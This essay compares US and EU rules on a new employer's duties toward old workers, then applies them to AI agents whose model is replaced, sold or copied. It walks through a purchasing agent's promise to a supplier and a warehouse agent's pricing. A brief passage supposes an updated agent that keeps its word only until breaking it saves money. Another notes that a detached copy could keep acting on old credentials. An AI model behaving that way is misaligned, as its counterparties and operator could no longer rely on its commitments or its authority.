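All these protections can disappear if the old employer is bankrupt. Under Article 5(1), Articles 3 and 4 do not apply to a sale in insolvency proceedings that aim to liquidate the seller's assets under the supervision of a public authority, unless national law provides otherwise. Thüsing and Horler think the protections could do more harm than good in such a sale because they might deter buyers. If the pump plant fails and the only bidder wants 60 of its 100 workers, a rule that makes the bidder take all 100 may leave everyone without a job.

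The argument is weaker when several bidders want the plant, because the exception then mostly lets the winner choose its staff and cut their pay, though creditors may gain through a higher price. Thüsing and Horler reported in 2012 that Germany applied its transfer rules in insolvency too, while Britain excluded proceedings aimed at liquidation.

Article 5(2) lets countries that keep the protections in place during insolvency relax them in two ways. They may free the new employer from liability for the old employer's unpaid wages, provided that the workers get at least the protection EU law requires when an employer becomes insolvent. They may also let the employer and the workers' representatives agree on worse terms to save the business and its jobs. At the pump plant, the machinists' representatives could then accept $27 instead of $31 if that kept the bidder interested. In an ordinary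 sale, no individual machinist could validly agree to a pay cut made because of the sale.

Employers have a reason to make an ordinary sale look like a bankruptcy, and Article 5(4) requires countries to prevent such misuse. Pre-packs, which are sales arranged in private before a bankruptcy and completed just after it, are harder to judge. In *Smallsteps* (2017), the Court of Justice refused to apply the exception to a Dutch pre-pack because its aim was to keep the business going rather than to liquidate it. In *Heiploeg* (2022), the Court accepted that the exception can cover a pre-pack whose main aim is to pay creditors as much as possible, as long as legislation governs the procedure. The two aims are hard to separate because a business often sells for the highest price while it is still running.

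## The same transactions under both systems

In the United States, the Lockheed guards and the Fall River dyers won only a duty on their new employers to bargain. In Europe, the guards would probably have kept their old pay, and the dyers would probably have got nothing. The answers below apply the Acquired Rights Directive as the Court of Justice reads it today, without considering any particular country's law.

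### The Lockheed guards in Europe

Burns took over the guarding of a Lockheed plant from Wackenhut and started with 42 guards, 27 of whom had worked for Wackenhut. Justice Rehnquist thought Burns could not be a successor because it had acquired nothing from Wackenhut. A European court would clearly not treat the lack of dealings between the two firms as an obstacle. The European Court of Justice confirmed in *Securitas* (2017), a case about guards at a port in the Azores, that two contractors need no contract with each other, because a transfer can take place through a third party such as their client.

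Wackenhut's guard operation at Lockheed was very probably an economic entity too. According to Rehnquist's dissent in the US Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Burns Security Services* (1972), Wackenhut, the old employer, ran each site as a separate unit, and its guards at Lockheed had one continuing task. Burns often moved its own guards between sites, which Rehnquist counted against the union. That would matter less under the directive, because the entity has to exist under the old employer.

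It is harder to say whether the entity kept its identity. In the Azores, Securitas refused to take on the old contractor's guards. On the last day, one of them handed over their firm's radios, but Securitas gave those to the port company and supplied its own guards with other radios and uniforms. The European Court of Justice told the Portuguese judges to check whether equipment essential to the guarding had passed to Securitas, including anything the port company had lent to both firms. The port itself did not count, because it was what the guards were protecting. By the same reasoning, the Lockheed plant would not count either, so the guards there would have to rely mainly on the number of people Burns hired.

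The law on that point is fairly settled. The European Court of Justice's *Ángel Somoza Hermo and Ilunión Seguridad SA v Esabe Vigilancia SA* (2018) concerned a Spanish collective agreement that requires a new security contractor to take over guards with at least seven months' service. The Court treated guarding as labour-intensive and held that the directive can apply when the new firm takes on most of the guards, even if the agreement forced it to. Gómez-Acebo & Pombo's *Critical decision for European case law on transfers of contracts of employment* (2018), a law firm's note, describes this part of the ruling as repeating well-known statements.

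A European judge would need to know how many guards Wackenhut had at the plant, and the American opinion doesn't say. The summary printed above the opinion refers to "27 of the 42 Wackenhut guards", but the opinion gives 42 as the size of Burns's workforce, so the summary may have confused the two. If Wackenhut had fewer than 54 guards there, the 27 that Burns hired were a majority of them. A transfer therefore seems likely, but a court could decide either way, especially since Burns brought its own supervisors and the European Court of Justice, in *Grafe and Pohle*, listed management staff among the things that make up an entity's identity.

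If there was a transfer, Burns would owe much more than it did under US law. It would take over the contracts of all the Wackenhut guards assigned to the plant, including any it had turned away. It would also have to observe the terms of their three-year agreement until 1970, or for one year if the country had set that limit. The directive would not extend those terms to the 15 guards Burns brought from elsewhere, so guards at the same plant might earn different wages.

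The directive's rule is close to the one the Board wanted and all nine justices rejected. The US Supreme Court warned that under the Board's rule the old guards would become Burns's employees, with their seniority, vacations and protection against dismissal, and Burns might also inherit debts accumulated under past contracts. Five years later, the directive imposed most of these obligations on new employers but left out company pensions.

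The union's position would be less certain than the guards' pay. Under Article 6 of the EU directive, the union's representatives would keep their status only if the site stayed autonomous, and Burns, which managed many sites together, might have absorbed it. The insolvency exception would not apply, because Wackenhut was still in business and had bid for the new contract.

### The Fall River dyers in Europe

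Fall River Dyeing reopened part of Sterlingwale's closed dye works with the same machines and some of the same people. Sterlingwale was clearly an economic entity while it was running, and it makes no difference that the new company acquired the plant through creditors and a customer.

Dyeing depends on equipment, so under the directive the company would lose one of its better arguments, that by mid-January it had hired only about 36 of more than 150 laid-off workers. In asset-based work, a new employer can't prevent a transfer just by not hiring the staff. The European Court of Justice has said the directive is meant to keep employment contracts going "even against the wishes of the transferee".

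A European court could still decide either way on whether the business kept its identity. The company got most of the property and machinery, did the same kind of dyeing, and drew over half its volume from Sterlingwale's old customers. But it bought no trade name, goodwill or customer list, and had given up converting. The American majority gave such points little weight, but a European court would have to consider them. The closure also lasted longer than the five months the Court of Justice accepted in the Spanish music school case.

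Even if the dyers proved a transfer, most of them would probably lose. Under the directive, the new employer inherits only contracts that exist on the date of the transfer, and Sterlingwale had laid off its production workers in February 1982, six months before the new company existed. National law would decide whether an indefinite layoff had ended their contracts. If it had, they would have to argue that Sterlingwale dismissed them because of the transfer.

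The music school case suggests how that argument would go. According to Taylor Wessing's *Colino Siguenza v Ayuntamiento de Valladolid and others C-472/16* (2018), the contractor dismissed its teachers well before the supposed transfer, when it could no longer pay them, and the Court thought this suggested a valid economic reason. It left the Spanish courts to check whether the dismissals and the late appointment of a new contractor were a deliberate attempt to avoid the directive. Sterlingwale had also run out of money. The dyers' lawyer would at least ask about Herbert Chace, who resigned as its vice president in the month of the layoff and later helped found the new company. But the US Supreme Court's *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987) reports that Sterlingwale's president spent the following months looking for a partner to save the business, which makes a similar attempt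 unlikely.

If the contracts had survived, a company that wanted 55 workers for its first shift would have inherited more than 150, along with any vacation pay Sterlingwale still owed them. It could have dismissed some for economic reasons, but it would have had to justify the dismissals. It would probably not have inherited any collective terms, because the union's agreement had expired in April.

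The insolvency exception probably wouldn't help the company, because it applies only to proceedings under a public authority's supervision. Sterlingwale assigned its assets for the benefit of creditors and hired a private liquidator, and the American opinion mentions no public supervision. If a court-appointed trustee had sold the plant in bankruptcy, the exception would very likely have applied, and the dyers would have lost their claims unless national law protected them.

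### Two ways of counting

Both systems count how many of the old employer's workers the new employer hires. American law measures that number as a share of the new workforce, while the EU test for labour-intensive work measures it as a share of the old workforce.

Suppose a cleaning firm with 100 workers loses its contract, and the new firm hires 30 of them into a total workforce of 50. They make up 60 percent of the new workforce, which is the share that matters in America, so the new firm probably has to bargain with the union there. They were only 30 percent of the old workforce, which is the share that matters in Europe, so there is probably no transfer under European law. If the new firm instead hires 60 of them into a total workforce of 150, the American share is 40 percent and the European share is 60 percent. It then has no duty to bargain in America, but in Europe it may have to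 take over all 100 contracts, including those of the 40 people it didn't want.

If the old and new workforces are the same size, old workers' share of the new workforce equals the share of old workers hired. If the sizes differ, the two tests can give opposite results when the number of old workers hired falls between half of one workforce and half of the other. A shrinking business is therefore more likely to meet the American test, and a growing one the European test. In mid-January, after the business had shrunk, former Sterlingwale employees made up 65 percent of Fall River Dyeing's workforce, but the company had hired less than 24 percent of the workers Sterlingwale laid off.

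Each count suits the legal question it helps answer. An American union will represent the new employer's workers, so it makes sense to ask how many of them it represented before. The European court asks whether an existing team has moved, so it needs to know how much of the team is left behind.

EU law sets no fixed percentage, and skills count as well as numbers. A new employer that takes on only a minority of the workers does not meet the test under *Securitas*, but hiring more than half may not be enough. If the 60 cleaners all did routine work, and the 40 left behind included every supervisor and everyone who could clean the laboratories, a judge might find that the working team had not transferred.

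The parties could also dispute the totals. The 30 cleaners might have been a separate crew with their own supervisor, looking after one building. A European court could then treat the crew as the entity, all of which had moved. In America, the dispute is more likely to be about the date on which the workforce is counted. If the growing firm hired the 60 old cleaners first and reached a representative workforce at 100, they would make up 60 percent of the workforce on that date, and the firm would have to bargain even though it later grew to 150.

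### The rules side by side

The table leaves out most national variations.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Substantial continuity. For the duty to bargain, also a majority of the new workforce from the predecessor and a request from the union | Transfer of an economic entity that keeps its identity |
| Viewpoint | Mainly that of the workers who were kept on | A court's overall view of the organisation, including assets and customers the workers may never notice |
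| What passes | The duty to bargain, but not the old collective agreement unless the successor accepts it | Employment contracts, and collective terms for a time, but usually not company pensions |
| Past wrongs | A buyer that continues the business may have to remedy the seller's unfair labor practices | Debts under the employment contracts pass, such as unpaid wages |
| Role of knowledge | Needed for liability for the seller's unfair labor practices | None. Claims pass even if the seller hid them |
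| Consent | The successor is bound only by terms it accepts, and must choose to hire the workers | Neither employer can stop a contract from passing, but a worker can refuse to move |
| Later changes | The successor usually sets the first terms, then must bargain to agreement or deadlock before changing them | Allowed as before the transfer, but not because of it. Later collective deals bind only an employer with some influence over its terms |
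| Ways of escape | Hire fewer of the old workers, as long as the reason isn't their union | Leave most of the staff behind in labour-intensive work, avoid taking the equipment in asset-based work, or buy from a supervised liquidation |

### A looser bond and a tighter one

An American company that a court finds to be a successor has to negotiate with the union but can reject every proposal, whereas a European successor takes on the previous employer's payroll. A mistaken finding therefore burdens an American company much less, which may be why American law allows a finding of continuity at a dye works that had been shut for months.

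Each system provides some evidence for this trade. In America, a buyer must reinstate a fired worker only if it knew of the violation, a condition that doesn't apply to the lighter duty to bargain. In Europe, the Court of Justice first suggested that similar work was enough for a transfer, then retreated in *Süzen* after critics complained about the burden on employers.

But a legal system can make a new employer's obligations both easy to trigger and strict. Britain's rule on changes of service provider requires the new contractor to take the old staff whether or not it wants them, and the Spanish agreement does much the same for guards. Both apply mainly to services, where a client still needs the work done. A failing factory may not find a buyer on those terms, so the trade-off is harder to avoid there.

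The looser US rule also frees a union at once from concessions it made to a struggling employer. Under the Board's rejected rule, either side could have held the other to the old agreement until it expired. Freedom from the old agreement is little use to a union too weak to strike, and the Lockheed guards' union evidently preferred to keep the agreement, since it asked Burns to honor it.

Holding a new contractor to the old one's labor terms also has a cost, which the client may bear. Rehnquist worried that Lockheed would bear the cost of a generous deal between Wackenhut and its guards even after Lockheed's contract with Wackenhut had ended. If every bidder expects to inherit the same wages, none can win by cutting them, which protects the guards and may raise the price of guarding. Under *Burns*, a bidder can offer Lockheed a lower price by paying the guards less.

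### What happens to pay and jobs

This comparison of legal rules includes no figures on how pay and employment change after a transfer, so it can't show which system leaves workers better off. The judgments give only isolated examples, such as the Helsinki bus drivers in *Liikenne*, and workers who do well after a change of employer have little reason to sue.

A useful study would compare workers whose employer changed with similar workers whose employer didn't, and follow both groups for several years, including anyone who lost a job. In Britain, for example, researchers could compare cleaning and guarding contracts that changed hands shortly before and after the 2006 rule took effect. They would also have to look for sales that never happened, since some businesses may have closed because nobody wanted to take on their old contracts. The Supreme Court feared this harm in *Burns*, and a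 study of only the businesses that found a buyer would miss it.

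## What could count as the same AI agent after an update

On Friday, a company's purchasing agent promised a supplier thirty days' notice before any change to the delivery schedule. On Monday, the agent is running on a new model. The supplier wants to know whom it can hold to the promise and whether the notice will actually come. What a company owes can differ from what its agent does. The company may still owe the notice even if the updated agent never sends it. If another company bought the agent last week, that buyer may owe nothing, even though the agent still acts on every promise in its memory.

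### Who owes the notice

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents are not legal entities. An agent that makes a promise to a supplier therefore can't owe the supplier anything itself. If the promise binds anyone, it binds the operator for which the agent made it.

The operator still has the same obligations after it replaces the model, just as a company does after a share sale, because it is still the same legal person. The supplier doesn't have to prove that Monday's agent is the one it dealt with on Friday, just as it wouldn't have to prove that the operator still had the same purchasing manager.

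The supplier may have more trouble showing that the agent could bind the operator at all. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. Ordinary contract law presumably covers many cases, but an operator might argue that it had let the agent set delivery dates but not notice periods, and the update wouldn't make that argument stronger or weaker.

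Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding" to help with such disputes. It means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions, as a license plate links a car to its owner. They suggest the link could be evidence that an agent made a contract on someone's behalf.

An identity test becomes useful when the operator changes. Suppose the operator sells its purchasing business, including the agent and its memory, to a company that promised the supplier nothing. The supplier can no longer rely on the operator being the same legal person, but it might argue that the business is still the same.

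It can also be useful when the supplier relied on the agent's own behavior. Perhaps the supplier gave the operator a discount because the agent had never moved a delivery without warning in two years. After an update, the operator still owes the supplier notice of a moved delivery, and the supplier can sue if the notice doesn't arrive. But the supplier gave the discount for reliable deliveries, and suing over one wasted truckload may cost more than the load was worth.

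### GPT-5.4 leaves Codex

Operators of AI agents already face such replacements. According to *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of OpenAI's release notes, the company planned to remove GPT-5.4 from Codex, its agent for writing and changing software, on August 31, 2026 for users who signed in through ChatGPT. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement and told users to update any custom agents and scheduled tasks that relied on the old model. A task that checked a company's code every night could therefore continue in September with the same instructions and a different model.

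OpenAI designed Codex to make changing the model easy. Its guide *Codex Models* shows that one line in a settings file sets the model, and that users can switch models in the middle of a conversation. They can also connect Codex to models from other companies.

OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from Codex on October 14, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so a user who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at the August deadline would have had to move again about six weeks later. A supplier with a one-year contract could easily deal with three models during that year.

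An AI agent's name is a poor guide to what an update has changed, so changes may go unnoticed. In May 2026, OpenAI changed how GPT-5.5 Instant writes and formats its answers but kept the model's name, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). When OpenAI retired GPT-4o and other models from ChatGPT, it automatically moved the custom assistants that users had built on them to the closest newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Those assistants could keep their names even though the underlying model had changed.

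### The parts of an agent

The table lists the main parts of an agent and its surroundings, and how the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Terra would affect each.

| Part | What it contributes | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that generate the agent's output | New |
| Instructions | The agent's task and the rules it should follow | The user can keep them, but the new model may follow them differently |
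| Memory | Records of past dealings, including promises | Survives if the user stores it outside the model |
| Tools | Access to email, calendars or an ordering system | Can stay the same |
| Cryptographic keys | Secret codes that let others check where a message came from | Can stay the same |
| Operator | The legal person behind the agent's promises | The same |
| Customers and other counterparties | The people and companies the agent deals with | The same |

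Researchers disagree about which of these parts make up the agent. Chan and colleagues include the underlying model, along with its memory and the supporting software, so by their definition the switch to Terra replaces a component of the agent. They also define an agent instance as the agent running for one particular user, with its own history and tools.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It defines the agent by its identity, memory and code, and treats the model as something the agent uses. The model still shapes what the agent does and how well, but the user can replace it and still have the same agent.

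*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) builds on this view and also separates an agent's declared properties and commitments from its memory, which the agent can revise. If the operator stores the thirty-day promise to the supplier as an ordinary memory, the agent might later shorten it to "supplier prefers advance notice" when condensing its records. A list of commitments that the agent can't edit would prevent this, even if the underlying model changes.

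The closest legal work is *How to Count AIs* (2026), which covers how to tell AI agents apart in order to assign liability. In one of its hypotheticals, an agent starts as Claude 6.1 and gradually gets new weights, new instructions and new conversations. The paper does not identify the point at which the original agent ceases to exist, and it describes AI identity as an unsolved problem.

These views serve different purposes, so they conflict less than they seem to. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* uses "identity" in a functional sense, and its definition suits a user who wants to resume unfinished work on another server. A supplier that wants to know whether the agent is still as careful as before has good reason to count the model as part of the agent's identity. The identity test in *Spijkers* also depended on its purpose.

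### Matching the parts to the labor-law factors

This table lists the seven *Spijkers* factors beside the main facts that American courts and the National Labor Relations Board compare. No published work appears to apply labor successorship to AI agents, so the matches in the table are new and untested.

| *Spijkers* factor | Closest US factor | Closest feature of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Type of business | Type of business | The kind of work it does, such as buying parts |
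| Tangible assets | Production process and machines | Tools, and the computers it runs on |
| Value of intangible assets | No direct equivalent | Memory, keys and reputation |
| Staff taken over | Jobs and working conditions, and the separate count of workers | Model weights, perhaps |
| No separate factor, though managers can count as staff | Supervisors | Instructions, and the people who check its work |
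| Customers | Customers | Customers and other counterparties |
| Similarity of activities | Products | The tasks it performs and what they produce |
| Length of suspension | Length of the gap | Time offline |

The operator has no row because it corresponds to the employer, and both systems apply their tests only after the employer has changed.

The least certain comparison is between an AI agent's model and a business's staff. The model resembles a workforce because it does the work. But it also resembles a leased bus, because the operator usually pays another company to use it, and that company provides the same model to many other customers. The difference matters in European law, under which a cleaning business can't keep its identity without its cleaners, but a bus company can keep its identity without its old buses if outside constraints ruled them out.

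OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-5.4 looks like an outside constraint of this kind, but OpenAI kept the model available in Codex to users who signed in with an API key, a code for a developer account. Some operators could therefore have kept using it, and a court that treated models like buses would have to ask why they hadn't.

Other factors are much less informative for AI agents. A long closure can damage a slaughterhouse, but a user can switch models in Codex without ending the conversation. Time offline would therefore almost always suggest continuity, even if the new model behaved nothing like the old one. Similar activities are also weak evidence, since an operator can give the same purchasing work to any capable model. A court would have to decide mainly on the memory, the instructions and the model, and neither *Spijkers* nor *Fall River* establishes how to weigh those against each other.

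### The supplier is not part of the agent

In labor law, the workers whom the rules protect are also part of the business whose continuity the courts test. When most of a cleaning team moves to a new firm, the move is the evidence of continuity, and the cleaners benefit from that continuity. The supplier is in a different position because it is not part of the purchasing agent.

The supplier's nearest equivalent in the labor cases is a customer. Courts ask whether customers stayed with the business only to decide what the new employer owes its workers. In *Fall River*, the old customers' orders helped the union's case but gave the customers no rights.

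The worker counts in *Burns* and *Fall River* therefore have no real counterpart. Suppose the agent made promises to 40 suppliers, and 25 of them still trade with its new operator. The 25 have no union or shared contract, so it is hard to see why the promise to one of them should become more or less binding depending on whether the other 24 stay.

The workers' point of view, which guided the Supreme Court in *Fall River*, is also harder to apply to AI agents. A dyer could see that she had the same machine and the same supervisor, but a supplier sees only the agent's messages. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes a theory of how people decide whether an AI they know well is still the same one after an update. It deals mainly with embodied companions, and the cues that earlier research identified include appearance, voice, behavior and memory. An operator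 could easily keep a purchasing agent's name and tone while replacing whatever had made it reliable, so the supplier's impression that it is the same agent is poor evidence of how it will behave.

That impression could still matter if the operator encouraged it. An operator that told its suppliers "nothing has changed" after replacing the model would be open to much the same complaint as *Spruce Up* allows against an employer that misleads workers about their terms. This part of the labor rules carries over fairly well because it doesn't depend on the supplier being inside the business.

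Courts in the labor cases never had to deal with copies, because a workforce can't go to two buyers at once. *How to Count AIs* asks whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* asks whether two processes with the same copied memory can both be the original, and proposes rules on who may authorize a successor. If an operator sells one copy of its purchasing agent and keeps another, both copies will have a record of the thirty-day promise. Letting the operator name the successor would keep the records clear, but it would also let the operator assign the promise to whichever company was less likely to keep it. The Acquired Rights Directive denies employers that kind of choice over employment contracts.

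### Testing whether the behavior survives

The supplier's practical worry is easier to test than the agent's identity. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes a method that compares the change in an agent's behavior after a model swap with the variation between separate runs of the same agent. A language model can respond differently each time it runs, even without an update, so the paper uses the term "identity drift" only when the change is larger than that variation.

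To measure this, a tester first runs the old agent again in a fresh session to see how much its behavior normally varies. The tester then runs the new model with the same stored information and compares the results. An independent model scores the outputs without access to the agent's internal state. The tester also runs the same model with and without the stored information. If the choice of model consistently affects the outputs more than the stored information does, the information is not what preserves the agent's behavior. That would count against the idea that memory and code are enough to keep an agent the same, at least for a supplier that cares about what the agent does.

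For example, a tester might give the old purchasing agent 100 simulated schedule changes, twice, and find that it gives full notice in 97 cases the first time and 94 the second. If the new agent gives full notice in 95 cases, there is no sign of drift, but if it does so in 80, its behavior has probably changed, because chance alone typically produces a difference of about three cases between batches of 100.

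Rare failures are much harder to find. If the old agent forgot the notice once in 1,000 changes and the new one forgets it once in 100, the new agent fails ten times as often. Yet 100 trials of the new agent would have about a 37 percent chance of showing no failures. A supplier that could lose a whole season's crop to one missed notice would need a far larger test.

A test can also measure more than the supplier cares about. An updated agent might write in a very different style and still give notice every time, which would count as drift on some measures but make no difference to deliveries. Preserved behavior can also be bad for the supplier, since an agent that forgot half its promises before the update might still forget half of them afterward. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* treats "the model performs well" and "the behavior is preserved" as separate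 claims.

*How to Count AIs* raises the deeper doubt that two instances can behave similarly while pursuing different goals. The old agent might give notice because its instructions tell it to keep promises, and the new one because notice has so far cost nothing. They would produce the same results until breaking the promise saved the operator a lot of money. In discussing trust between agents, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly notes that high stakes may put an agent under extreme pressure to break its word, even if someone can vouch for its everyday performance. Tests of the thirty-day promise should therefore include cases where keeping it is expensive.

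*Identity Is More Than Recall* has a benchmark that isolates the model's effect by holding an agent's declared commitments fixed and varying the model. But every run starts with fresh private data, and the benchmark doesn't follow one agent through an actual migration. A purchasing agent would bring months of emails and half-finished orders into the update, and the new model might interpret those differently even if it respected the declared commitments.

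### IDs, certificates and deposits

A supplier could ask for assurance before it relies on an updated agent. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs, which would give each instance a unique identifier. An ID could also carry certificates about, for example, which tools the agent can use or how much a human supervises it.

An agent's ID can stay the same after an update as long as it still leads to the responsible operator, but a certificate about the agent's behavior may be true of GPT-5.4 and false of GPT-5.6 Terra. Chan and colleagues leave open when to revoke a certificate, but note that claims about an agent's future behavior could become outdated the longer it operates. A new model seems a better reason to revoke one than the passage of time.

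The certificate would have to identify the model precisely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the name "gpt-5.6" is an alias that sends requests to the Sol model, and an alias could later point to a different model. Even a full model name may not be enough, since OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant without renaming it. A cryptographic key doesn't solve this problem either, because a valid signature on the agent's message shows that the sender had the key, not which model wrote the message.

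A certificate's reliability also depends on its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. They cite evidence that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

A commitment device, which enforces a promise from outside the agent, could let the supplier rely less on the agent's behavior. For example, the operator could deposit $10,000 with a third party, which would pay the supplier if a delivery changed without thirty days' notice. The deposit would remain in place after an update, even if the new model were worse at retaining information.

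*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that the ability to commit generally benefits an agent that uses it carefully, but that others can exploit a commitment that is too rigid. Its example is Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer, which some have blamed for the chain's bankruptcy. An operator whose warehouse flooded would not want to choose between accepting thirty more days of deliveries and losing its deposit. The agreement would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and someone other than the agent would have to decide what counts as one.

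If the terms allow it, the deposit could also protect the supplier after a change of operator. The third party would hold the same $10,000 whoever ran the agent, but the new operator would have to agree to replace any money paid out.

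## Four changes to an AI agent, judged by the labor-law tests

Suppose, in an invented example, that a warehouse company runs an AI agent that rents out storage. At the start of May, the agent promises a toy importer 500 pallet spaces a week at $12 each until August 31. The invoices for the first four weeks come to $27,000 instead of $24,000, so the agent has already overcharged the importer $3,000. By June 1, the market price has risen to $15, thirteen weeks remain, and one of four things happens:

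1. The company replaces the agent's model but keeps its memory, cryptographic keys and customers.
2. Another firm buys the deployment, meaning the agent with its instructions, accounts and customers. It keeps the model and wipes the memory.
3. The company leaves the business and gives a copy of the agent to each of two firms, which take half the customers each.
4. A rival buys only the customer list and serves the customers with its own agent.

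The building belongs to a landlord who rents space to anyone, so it doesn't help to decide any of the four cases.

### Did the promise bind the warehouse company?

The changes matter only if the promise bound the company in May, and it very probably did. American state law has long allowed software to make contracts. Every state except New York (Proskauer, *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*) has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, for a total of 49 (Future of Privacy Forum, *From Chatbot to Checkout*). Under Massachusetts's version, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*).

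The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has drafted a similar statute that countries can enact. Under its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The user can't disown an action merely because its outcome was unexpected. An optional article protects the user against obvious errors. If the agent had promised the spaces at $1.20 and the importer should have known that the company did not expect that price, the importer could not rely on the promise.

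Lawyers disagree about why the user is responsible. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) predicts that courts will instinctively turn to agency law, which governs people who act for others. But in law an agent must agree to act under someone else's control, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software doesn't agree to anything. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) agrees with the legal scholar Deborah DeMott that an AI agent is a tool of the company that deploys it, however independently it operates.

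On DeMott's view, the $12 promise is the company's own. Under agency law, the company could argue that the agent had no authority to make the promise, but it might have ratified the deal by keeping the May payments once it knew the terms. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* mentions ratification as one way to hold companies to contracts their AI agents negotiate. The company would not succeed in blaming the agent as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that the airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts.

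These rules settle much less about June. None of the ten articles in UNCITRAL's model law covers a replaced system or a new operator. On a natural reading, the attribution rule makes the warehouse company responsible for the promise made in May, and whoever runs the agent in June responsible for June's invoices.

American lawmakers don't seem to be rushing to fill this gap. The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, announced seven new committees in February 2026. Their subjects range from deed fraud to pet ownership after divorce, according to the commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), but none covers contracts made by AI agents. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two US senators announced on October 1, 2026, addresses hacking by agents rather than their contracts. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My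 AI Agent* (2026) explains that it could make those who build or run the agents liable for the hacking.

### A new model in the same company

Replacing the model does not change who owes what, because the operator is still the same legal person. The importer still pays $12 and can still claim its $3,000, and neither *Burns* nor the directive is needed to reach that result.

An operator can apparently make such a replacement without losing records. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* describes an agent that kept its memory and the identifiers of its old tasks when its operator moved it from Codex to Claude. In a supervised test, an agent also completed five round trips between Codex and another system, Muse. The paper does not claim that the agents behaved the same way afterward. The warehouse company's new model might find the note about $12 in its memory and still bill $15. The importer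 would then have an ordinary claim for another $1,500 a week.

The warehouse company might try to recover that money from its AI provider. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that users could argue that an update breaches good faith if it makes an agent less accurate, even if the contract doesn't mention updates. But Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The importer can claim from the warehouse company either way.

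### A new operator and an empty memory

In the second change, the new firm ordinarily owes the importer nothing unless it agreed to take over the promise. The warehouse company stays liable, but if it has paid out the sale price and dissolved, the importer would have to rely on an identity test to claim against the new firm.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* defines an agent as its identity, memory and code, so wiping the memory destroys a large part of the agent. A court that treated the model as the agent's workforce would find that the whole workforce had moved to the new firm. But having the same model can't be enough to make it the same agent, because the provider rents that model to many other businesses. The rival in the fourth change might use it too, and that wouldn't make the rival's agent the same as the warehouse company's.

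The new firm could not have got the memory, the instructions or the customers from the provider, and it had all three on June 1, before it wiped anything. The labor cases give some support for judging continuity by what the firm received. In *Klarenberg*, an employer could not escape the directive just by breaking up the unit it had taken over. On that reasoning, the agent kept its identity at the sale, and the wipe came too late to change that. But *Klarenberg* also required the functional link between the unit's parts to survive, and an agent that no longer knows its customers' prices may have lost that link.

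If the new firm is a successor under *Burns*, it has to negotiate with the importer but can start at $15. If it had told the customers that nothing would change, *Spruce Up* suggests it would have to keep the $12 price until the two sides reached agreement or deadlock.

Whether the firm is liable for the $3,000 depends on what it knew. In *Golden State*, the Board inferred the buyer's knowledge mainly from a manager who had followed the case and stayed on. The closest equivalent to that manager here is the agent's memory, which the firm has deleted. But the firm had the memory before deleting it, and under the Seventh Circuit's approach in *Musikiwamba*, a buyer is normally responsible for finding out what the seller owes. The analogy is also loose because *Golden State* concerned a statutory violation, while a billing error may be only a debt.

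By analogy with the directive, the new firm would take over both the $12 price and the $3,000 debt, even if it hadn't known about them. The directive also normally releases the old employer. A similar release here could hurt the importer, which would have to collect from a debtor it hadn't chosen. Contract law generally requires a creditor's consent before a new debtor replaces the old one. A rule for agents would therefore do better to follow Germany and keep the seller liable alongside the buyer for a time.

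### One agent becomes two

On June 1, the two copies have the same model, memory and keys, so any test that compares the agent before and after the change must produce the same result for both. If passing the test made a firm liable for the promise, the importer could demand 500 spaces at $12 from each firm. It needs only 500, but it could rent out the other 500 at $15 and make $19,500 by the end of August.

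The obvious way to choose between the firms is by which one took the importer's account. If a single contract covers both firms' customers, a court could divide it, much as the Court of Justice divided a project manager's contract in *ISS*. Pallet spaces are much easier to divide than a project manager's work. If the importer stores toys for two regions and needs 300 spaces for one and 200 for the other, each firm could owe the spaces for its own region.

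*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* also treats the copies as separate, but it does so because it classes a copy under independent control as a fork with its own identity. If one owner runs several copies, the paper's rules allow only one to have authority to act. These rules work only if the copies follow them, and the paper does not claim to stop a detached copy that still has working credentials. The importer might therefore receive correctly signed invoices from both firms.

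*Golden State* suggests that if both firms knew about the overcharge, the importer could collect the $3,000 from either one, but only once. That seems hard on the firm that did not get the importer's account, because it will never earn anything from that customer. The warehouse company's promise to reimburse both firms would solve this, as long as the company could pay.

### A customer list without the agent

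The rival in the fourth change has the importer's name and perhaps its old price. Whether customers are transferred is one of the *Spijkers* factors, and Advocate General Slynn accepted that a sale of customer lists could sometimes be a transfer. But the rival uses its own agent with its own instructions and memory, so it probably owes the importer nothing under any of the three analogies.

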